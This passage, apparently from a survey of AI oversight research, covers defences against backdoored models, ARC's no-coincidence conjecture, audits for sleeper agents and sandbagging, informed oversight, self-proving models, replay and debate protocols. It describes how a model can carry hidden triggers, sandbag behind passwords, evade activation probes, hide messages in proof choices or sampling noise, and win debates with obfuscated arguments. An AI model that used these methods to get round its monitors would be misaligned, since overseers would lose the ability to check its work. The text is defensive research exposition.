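This defence evaluates one tree once, whereas retraining and voting needed 400 billion recorded answers in the earlier example. But it works only if the planted change affects extremely few inputs. If the agent may change one input in a million, the trigger might reach only depth 10 in both trees. Ordinary inputs also reach that depth in a balanced tree with 1,000 leaves, so depth would not distinguish the trigger from them. The proof also assumes uniformly random inputs, but the bits of real loan applications are correlated.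 Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that are constant on separate regions, perhaps even without uniform inputs.

They call a defence mechanistic if it uses the structure of the computation in this way. They think such defences might work better against deceptive alignment than retraining, which could reproduce the deception. The part of the model that detects the end of training should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs, and an overseer might be able to notice this pattern.

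### A wrong answer from ordinary-looking steps

A similar defence for Boolean formulas, which combine bits using AND and OR gates, would note the combination of 0s and 1s that arrives at each gate and reject the input if any gate receives a rare one. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defence. In the four-bit version, the original formula outputs 1 if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. The altered formula is

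$$\big((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3,$$

where $\vee$ means OR and adjacent terms are joined by AND. It gives the wrong answer only on the input 1110.

The version for $n$ bits follows the same pattern, and its only trigger is $n-1$ ones followed by a zero. With $n=100$, the trigger is one input in about $10^{30}$. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of input values at least one time in eight, so no single gate's behavior looks unusual on the trigger.

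The formula passes a value from one bit to the next. If the last bit of the input is 1, the value equals the latest bit, so it is often 1. If the last bit is 0, the value stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. At each gate, a 1 that arises in this rare way looks the same as a common one.

Multiplying out the brackets separates the two cases and gives

$$x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}\;\vee\;x_{n-1}x_n.$$

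The first term is the planted change, and the second is the original formula. With $n=100$, the first term equals 1 for only one in $2^{99}$ random inputs, so an overseer that checks the rewritten formula catches the trigger immediately.

Multiplying out can make a formula far too long. A hundred brackets of the form $(a_i\vee b_i)$ joined by AND turn into $2^{100}$ terms. The overseer needs a short rewriting that exposes the flaw, and Christiano and colleagues have no general method for finding one. For general circuits, the obfuscation theorem rules out any efficient defence that always works, including one based on rewriting.

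### Estimating how often a model will misbehave

ARC also wants to use a model's structure before deployment, to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic that it has never done in a test. In a simple example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the overseer can tell from the structure that the conditions are independent, it can multiply their probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities takes a few million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

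ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones, though the term has no formal definition. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a function averages 0, but the function outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, until the function's structure provided a reason to expect 1s elsewhere. This helps against a deceptive model, which may behave well on the inputs that overseers test.

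ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the hypothesis that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, if it is given a short explanation of the network's structure. Let $M(c,x)$ be the network's output in context $c$ on a random input $x$. In about the time that $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network take, the estimator $G$ must achieve

$$\mathbb E_c\big[(G(c)-\mathbb E_x[M(c,x)])^2\big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big].$$

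The right-hand side is the average squared error from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The explanation may be as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to understand it, because only the estimator uses it.

An estimator that is only as accurate as sampling can miss a rare flaw. If $M$ is 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, its variance is about $p$, so the permitted error is about $\varepsilon\sqrt p$. That is smaller than $p$ only when $1/\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $1/p$, and $1/p$ is about the number of runs it takes to hit the flaw by chance. ARC expects trained networks to have enough structure for the estimator to do far better than the principle requires. *Where did D go?* points out a further gap between ARC's original plan, which involves searching for inputs that cause catastrophes, and the formal principle, which requires accuracy only on average over random contexts.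 Accuracy on average may not catch a backdoor, because an agent with the key can choose its context.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's belief that such explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates always send different inputs to different outputs. For such a circuit $C$ on $3n$ bits, let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which takes a circuit $C$ and a string $\pi$, such that:

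1. For every $C$ that has the property $P(C)$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

With $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. The chance that none does is around $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have the property for an obvious reason. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some reason that $V$ can check.

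If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean that short proofs exist even for claims that no input does a certain thing, which most complexity theorists doubt. The 99% requirement lets $V$ accept arguments weaker than proofs. For example, a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has the property by chance about 37% of the time. $V$ must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and Neyman expects that it will have to accept the others too.

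The property stands in for a claim like "this model never does X", which an overseer can't confirm by testing every input. If the conjecture holds and extends to neural networks, a short argument exists for every true claim of this kind that would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence. But the argument might not be a proof, and $V$ is reliable only on typical random circuits, so a malicious agent could look for an atypical case where $V$ is wrong.

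Obfuscation doesn't obviously contradict the conjecture. For an obfuscated circuit, $\pi$ could contain the original circuit, an explanation of its behaviour, and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. $V$ could then repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. But an overseer with only the obfuscated circuit might have no feasible way to find that $\pi$. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes building the explanation during training, as structure enters the weights. If building the explanation took as long as the training, the whole process would take twice as long.

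There isn't much evidence for the conjecture yet. According to Hilton, ARC would have to abandon it if the property turned out not to be rare in random circuits, but a 2025 theorem by Gay and colleagues implies that the property is rare. Neyman reports that ARC used a method suggested by a reader to generate small circuits with the property, and the reason they had it was obvious from looking at them. The reason could be harder to see in larger circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Neyman suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the conjecture if it is true.

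*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of this conjecture for neural networks with random weights. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether it is true, but argue that if it is false, that would suggest inscrutable circuits are common, including inside AI models. They show that very wide networks of this kind behave like random functions if the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and its output averages zero when its inputs follow a bell curve. The function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't unless it is shifted down by about 0.40.

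The proposed coincidence is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose $n$ entries are all negative. As stated, this property seems too common. Each output is all negative with probability about $2^{-n}$, so about 37% of random networks have the property, and no $V$ could accept all of them while rejecting 99% of random networks. The property would be rare enough if it instead required that no input make the first half of the output all negative.

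### Progress on random networks

ARC's clearest practical success so far is with untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described an algorithm that estimates the average output of such a network from its weights, without running it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic network made of successive layers. The calculation is easy for a single ReLU unit. If its weights are 3 and 4 and its two inputs are independent standard Gaussians, their weighted sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx1.99$.

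The inputs to later layers aren't exactly Gaussian, so the algorithm also passes corrections from layer to layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general method as alternating between one exact step of the computation and a simplification that stops the description from growing exponentially.

For a fixed depth and a large enough width $n$, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy about $n$ times faster than sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimised the code for its hardware. It could also sometimes estimate probabilities to within 30% even when they were a hundred times smaller than the smallest that a similar amount of sampling could detect.

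The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, because the algorithm leaves out particular corrections that training can make important. ARC hopes to maintain an explanation that identifies those corrections and to update it at every training step, but has not shown how.

### Judging the reason for an answer

An overseer might also want to know whether a model gave a good answer for the right reason. ARC calls this goal mechanistic anomaly detection. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts how a diamond in a vault will look on security cameras. It may predict that the diamond will appear intact because it will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in both cases, so the overseer has to look for a difference in how the model arrived at them. ARC has mostly set this work aside for now, and *A Mike's-Eye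 View* acknowledges that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture.

Experiments with simple detectors have given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), researchers trained language models to behave oddly under simple conditions. Some detectors identified the odd cases very well, but results varied across tasks. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* tested methods that estimate how parts of a network influence its output. These methods did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Detection worked better on batches of inputs than on single inputs, but batch detection is less useful to a bank that has to decide on a single application.

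### Audits of trained models

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for reading activations. It takes a weighted sum of them, with weights fitted to distinguish, for example, honest answers from deceptive ones. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that linear probes could almost always detect when "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a trigger, were about to do so, though nobody had designed those models to fool a probe.

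In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two did worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, which had to raise their score by at least ten percentage points. The other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The earlier hidden-objectives audit had included no harmless models.

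A blue team of three or four people tried to identify the sandbaggers. At first it had 160 person-hours and access to transcripts, prompting and the models' activations, but could not train the models. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. It was therefore right about one model in five, while tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. Probes correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but the red team's distractions also set them off. The blue team had trouble calibrating the probes and didn't know how far to trust them.

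The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 worked examples per evaluation. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct example from the right task restored a sandbagger's full performance. Examples from other tasks did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests. Since training on the right example sometimes improved harmless models too, it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging. They could not reliably estimate detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice game.

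*AuditBench* (2026) is larger, with 56 models covering 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. It uses two methods of planting the behaviours and two levels of training against discovery. A language model acts as the investigator, questioning each model over several turns with tools that range from prompting methods to interpretability methods, which examine the model's internals. The investigator did best with tools that needed only black-box access. It may have been worse at using the other tools, so this result doesn't show that the weights hold less information than the outputs do. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a model without one.

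Behaviours that researchers plant in a model may also be a poor guide to those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that audit results can vary a lot with how a behaviour was trained into the model, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

### Whether trained flaws resemble cryptographic ones

The password locks in the UK audit were much weaker than cryptographic ones. If the red team had encrypted the weights that held an ability, using the password as the key, one worked example would not have unlocked it. Instead, the red team used ordinary training, which left the ability in a form that a little more training could recover. This fits Kaneko's result that poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm could learn from examples. The blue team's difficulties came mostly from misleading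 clues and unreliable tools, and none came from cryptography.

A deliberate agent can go beyond ordinary training by writing a signature check directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did for language models, or by training a model to evade inspection. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to have the same activations on poisoned inputs as clean models. If the match were perfect, a probe that reads only those activations could not detect the backdoor, although the altered behaviour must still come from later in the computation.

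Some flaws in trained networks may be more like the one in Read's formula, which involves no cryptography. Current tools would miss such flaws, but a transformation that nobody has found yet would reveal them. A more capable overseer would have a better chance of finding that transformation.

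## Making the agent show its work

An overseer that can't read an agent's computation can ask the agent to explain its work. A more capable overseer should be able to follow the explanation, because the agent learned whatever it knows about its output through steps that the overseer could also have taken. The overseer could quickly check a plagiarist's source, or the string behind a shortcut answer in Christiano's toy model, but it is hard to give the agent a reason to reveal it.

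### Paying for explanations

One of Christiano's ideas was to train a second model to extract explanations from the agent. This model could inspect the agent's internal activity and be rewarded for giving the overseer useful information. But it starts out as poor as the overseer at interpreting that activity, and finding the relevant fact in it may be much harder than the agent's own task. The agent also scores better when nobody discovers its flaws, so training may favour agents whose reasons are hard to extract.

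The agent itself already has the relevant facts. Christiano therefore also considered rewarding it for an output $y$ and an explanation $e$ together, an idea that Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, takes as a starting point. The reward can be written as

$$B(x,y,e)+\lambda\,I(e),$$

where $B$ is the overseer's score after reading the explanation, $I$ measures how much the explanation told the overseer, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

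Suppose an original story would score 0.6, while a copied story would score 0.9 if the agent kept quiet about its source and 0.1 if it named the source. Suppose also that naming the source counts as one unit of information, which adds $\lambda$ to the reward, and that an original story gets no reward for information because it has no source to name. The total reward is then 0.6 for the original, 0.9 for copying silently, and $0.1+\lambda$ for copying and naming the source. No value of $\lambda$ makes the original the best choice, because copying silently always gets a higher reward. The agent does best by copying silently if $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and by copying and naming the source if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. In the second case, the user gets a well-documented derivative story.

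Saunders changes the timing so that the overseer scores each output before reading its explanation but after reading all earlier explanations. The overseer rewards only new information. With $\lambda=1$, the first copied story with a named source earns 1.9. From then on the overseer recognises the trick, so the same copy earns 0.1, less than the 0.6 for the original. Each story is a separate episode in training, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice reward on one story to earn more on a later one.

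This works only if explanations generalise. Suppose the agent has a library of a million books and names the one it copied. If the overseer learns only about that book, the agent can be rewarded for copying a million times, whereas an overseer that learns to compare every story with the whole library will stop rewarding copying almost at once. Saunders points out that rewarding each kind of explanation only once makes it harder for the agent to learn to explain. The agent may also be able to use a trick long before it can explain it, and the overseer can't detect the trick in the meantime. The scheme doesn't help with tricks whose explanations don't generalise. The toy model's shortcut seems to be one of these, because the agent can explain exactly how it works without helping the overseer recognise the next string made with it.

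In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests a way to study this experimentally. The agent rewrites data to hide a sensitive fact from the overseer, and trains a decoder that can still recover it. The decoder can serve as the explanation, because the overseer can run it to find out how much the data still reveal. The agent chooses how much noise to add to the decoder before handing it over, and the experimenter can use that amount to measure the agent's honesty.

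### Rare checks with large penalties

The overseer may not need an explanation if it has even a tiny chance of catching the agent. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders has the overseer draw a random hint, such as a few books to compare with the story. If cheating gains the agent $g$ and the hint exposes it with probability $p$, a penalty larger than $g/p$ makes cheating unprofitable on average. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it must be.

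If the overseer compares each story with 100 random books from a library of a million, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a story copied from a single book in the library. To deter copying, the penalty then has to be more than 10,000 times the gain from it. Over a million copied stories, training would apply the penalty about 100 times, which gives the agent something to learn from.

In the toy model, the overseer would have to guess a 160-bit string, so the penalty would have to be about $10^{48}$ times the gain. It would almost certainly never occur, even in a billion training episodes. Such a penalty could influence only an agent that understood the rule and reasoned about it, and Saunders assumes the agent does both.

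The scheme also assumes that the set of possible hints always contains one that would expose the cheating. A set that includes every short text probably meets this condition, but it may also include texts that would persuade the overseer that an innocent output was a cheat.

Large penalties also distort the behaviour of an agent that isn't sure whether it is breaking the rules. To avoid accidentally overlapping with a book it hasn't read, it might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because far more books are about Shakespeare. It would also prefer work whose flaws, if any, are hard to detect. Adjusting the penalty to the true chance of detection for each output would solve both problems, but the overseer usually doesn't know that chance. Using a lower bound on it instead would keep the deterrent and remove some of the excess caution.

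### Answers that come with proofs

The overseer can demand a proof when a good answer has a short one, as it does for the partial Sudoku but not for the cat pictures.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small language model to prove its own answers to a verifier, a program that checks them. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 60 the answer is 4, and the proof is the pair $(2,-7)$, because

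$$2\times212-7\times60=4.$$

Any number that divides both 212 and 60 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 4. The verifier only has to check this equation and confirm that 4 divides both numbers.

Without proofs, the model gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. After training on examples with proofs, it gave and proved the right answer 60.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted, raised this to about 78% but took four million iterations. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples worked best, raising it to 96.0%. That version was right 98.6% of the time, so an overseer that accepted only proven answers would reject the 1.4% of answers that were wrong and another 2.6% that were right but unproven.

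The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, even from a model with unlimited computing power that knows the verifier's code. A backdoor could therefore make the model answer wrongly, but the verifier would reject the answer. However, somebody has to write each verifier by hand for one exactly specified task, and Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each task. Nobody can write such a specification for a good story or for most loan decisions.

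Some tasks combine exact steps with human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, construct proofs for computations that consult an outside source, such as a human expert or a database. The result must be robust, meaning it stays the same if up to a small share $\varepsilon$ of the source's answers change. In their most efficient version, which is secure against agents limited to polynomial time, the overseer checks on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, that is around a hundred answers, ignoring constants, even if the computation used a million. They can also handle a source whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Databases can be converted into this form.

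Chen and colleagues explain that no method of this kind works for every computation. If changing a single answer can change the result, the overseer has to check every answer, and a planted flaw may well be the one answer that changes it.

### Running the agent again

A proof can also create a new place to hide a message. The pair $(17,-60)$ proves that 4 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 60 just as well as $(2,-7)$, and so do infinitely many other pairs. An agent can send a message through its choice of pair unless the verifier accepts only one of them, such as the smallest.

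Replay extends this idea to any output. A language model's output depends on its weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to pick each word. If the overseer has the weights and the prompt and supplies the random numbers, it can run the model itself and require exactly the same text. Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.7 and "big" a probability of 0.3, and the rule is to write "large" whenever the random number is below 0.7. If the overseer supplied 0.42, the word has to be "large". Whoever runs the model therefore can't hide a message in the choice of words.

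As with training, the same computation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. If the supplied number is 0.69999, the overseer may have to accept either word. If this happens for one word in a hundred, a 1,000-word report can still carry about 10 bits. Leaking a 128-bit key would then take 13 reports instead of one.

Replay takes the overseer no more computation than the agent used, and often less, because a language model can process a finished text all at once instead of word by word. An overseer with more computing power can therefore check everything. If the agent's owner won't release the weights, a zero-knowledge proof or trusted hardware could replace replay, as with training.

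But replay shows only that the output came from those weights. If the weights contain a backdoor, the classifier will approve the doctored application on every rerun. A model trained to encode facts about its prompt in its choice of words will produce the same coded text again. Anyone who can choose the prompt can try many until the output carries the message they want. To replay an agent that uses tools, the overseer also needs a trustworthy record of every file and web page the agent saw.

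### Paying a second agent to object

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge. If the opponent has read the same obscure book as the plagiarist, it can win by naming the book.

The opponent has to know what the agent knows. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving suggested making the two debaters similar and letting the opponent see the agent's thoughts or context. An agent that is stronger than its opponent, or very different from it, may still be able to hide things. For example, a rival firm hired to criticise the bank's classifier wouldn't have the backdoor key, so it couldn't demonstrate the backdoor.

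Debate can fail even when both sides know the same things. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics and other questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a large number whose prime factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this argument, since factoring is known to be hard. They saw no such way to recognise the obfuscated arguments about physics.

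To build one, the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues for the sub-claim, then repeats the process. It ends up either defending something true or having gathered enough plausible falsehoods to support a false answer.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, and neither debater knows where the error is. The judge would have to check 950 random steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length may look the same, with one debater saying that an error is unlikely and the other insisting that there must be one somewhere. Honest arguments can be this long because experts often know things from experience that take many more steps to explain to an outsider. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are short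 enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough to still hold despite a few errors.

### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. The agent divides its claim into sub-claims, and the opponent estimates the probability that each is true. The agent then picks a sub-claim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. That sub-claim is divided in the same way, and the process repeats until the debate reaches a sub-claim that the judge can settle directly.

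Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The opponent gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the agent bets that 90% is too low for some sub-claim, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. Obfuscation no longer helps the agent, because the agent can gain on average only if it knows something that the opponent's estimates don't reflect.

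Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates always exist and that the opponent can compute them with effort comparable to the agent's. The guarantee holds on average over many questions. The required computation includes a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 10 billion for ten, so each step must have few sub-claims.

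An honest agent can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. If two thirds of published studies support a drug, the claim that a majority do is stable with $\rho=4$. If a conclusion depends on all $q$ of its steps, $\rho=q$. The protocol can reject a true conclusion that has no stable argument, but a dishonest agent gains nothing from using an unstable one. The original definition of stability contained an error that undermined the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

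Commenting on the 2025 version, Barnes thought the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't handle the examples that first revealed the problem, because it excludes arguments in which errors can build up, such as a proof in which every step must be right.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler procedure that works on every question, not just on average. The agent lists its sub-claims and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, the agent loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with the more important ones more likely to be picked, and the process repeats.

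Suppose the agent claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of the 66 must then be wrong, so a randomly chosen one is false more than a quarter of the time. Over five levels of such claims, one debate has at least a $1/4^5$ chance of exposing the falsehood, or about one in a thousand, and 5,000 debates have a more than 99% chance. Examining everything would require checking $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, claims. But if all 99 sub-claims had to be true at every level, the debates would need as many checks as examining everything.

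Li and colleagues prove that this can't be improved much. Over $d$ levels, any method that can only query the judge needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries. The opponent in their protocol doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false, so a capable overseer could play that part itself. The protocol wouldn't help much against a planted flaw, because the claim that a program contains no malicious line depends on every line. The guarantee is therefore no better than reading the whole program would give.

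Combining real evidence is also harder than taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but leave open whether a judge can tell that evidence is independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of ten papers that all support a model's safety but share one assumption about how models behave. If that assumption is wrong, all ten may fail. They argue that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence, and that many sub-questions, such as how relevant an experiment is, remain hard for human experts to judge.

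### Tests of debate

Experiments published in 2026 have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs, so that debate wasn't credited with answers they already knew. Debate helped human judges, especially those who were less confident beforehand, but its effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to losses of accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for weak judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises a problem that could affect strong judges too.

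*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate made models less likely to exploit errors in the scores another AI system gave them. It leaves to future work tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, where an overseer most needs help.

Irving wrote in 2025 that most debate experiments since the original proposal had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Many also use judges less capable than the debaters, so they don't directly measure how much debate would help a more capable overseer that lacks only information.
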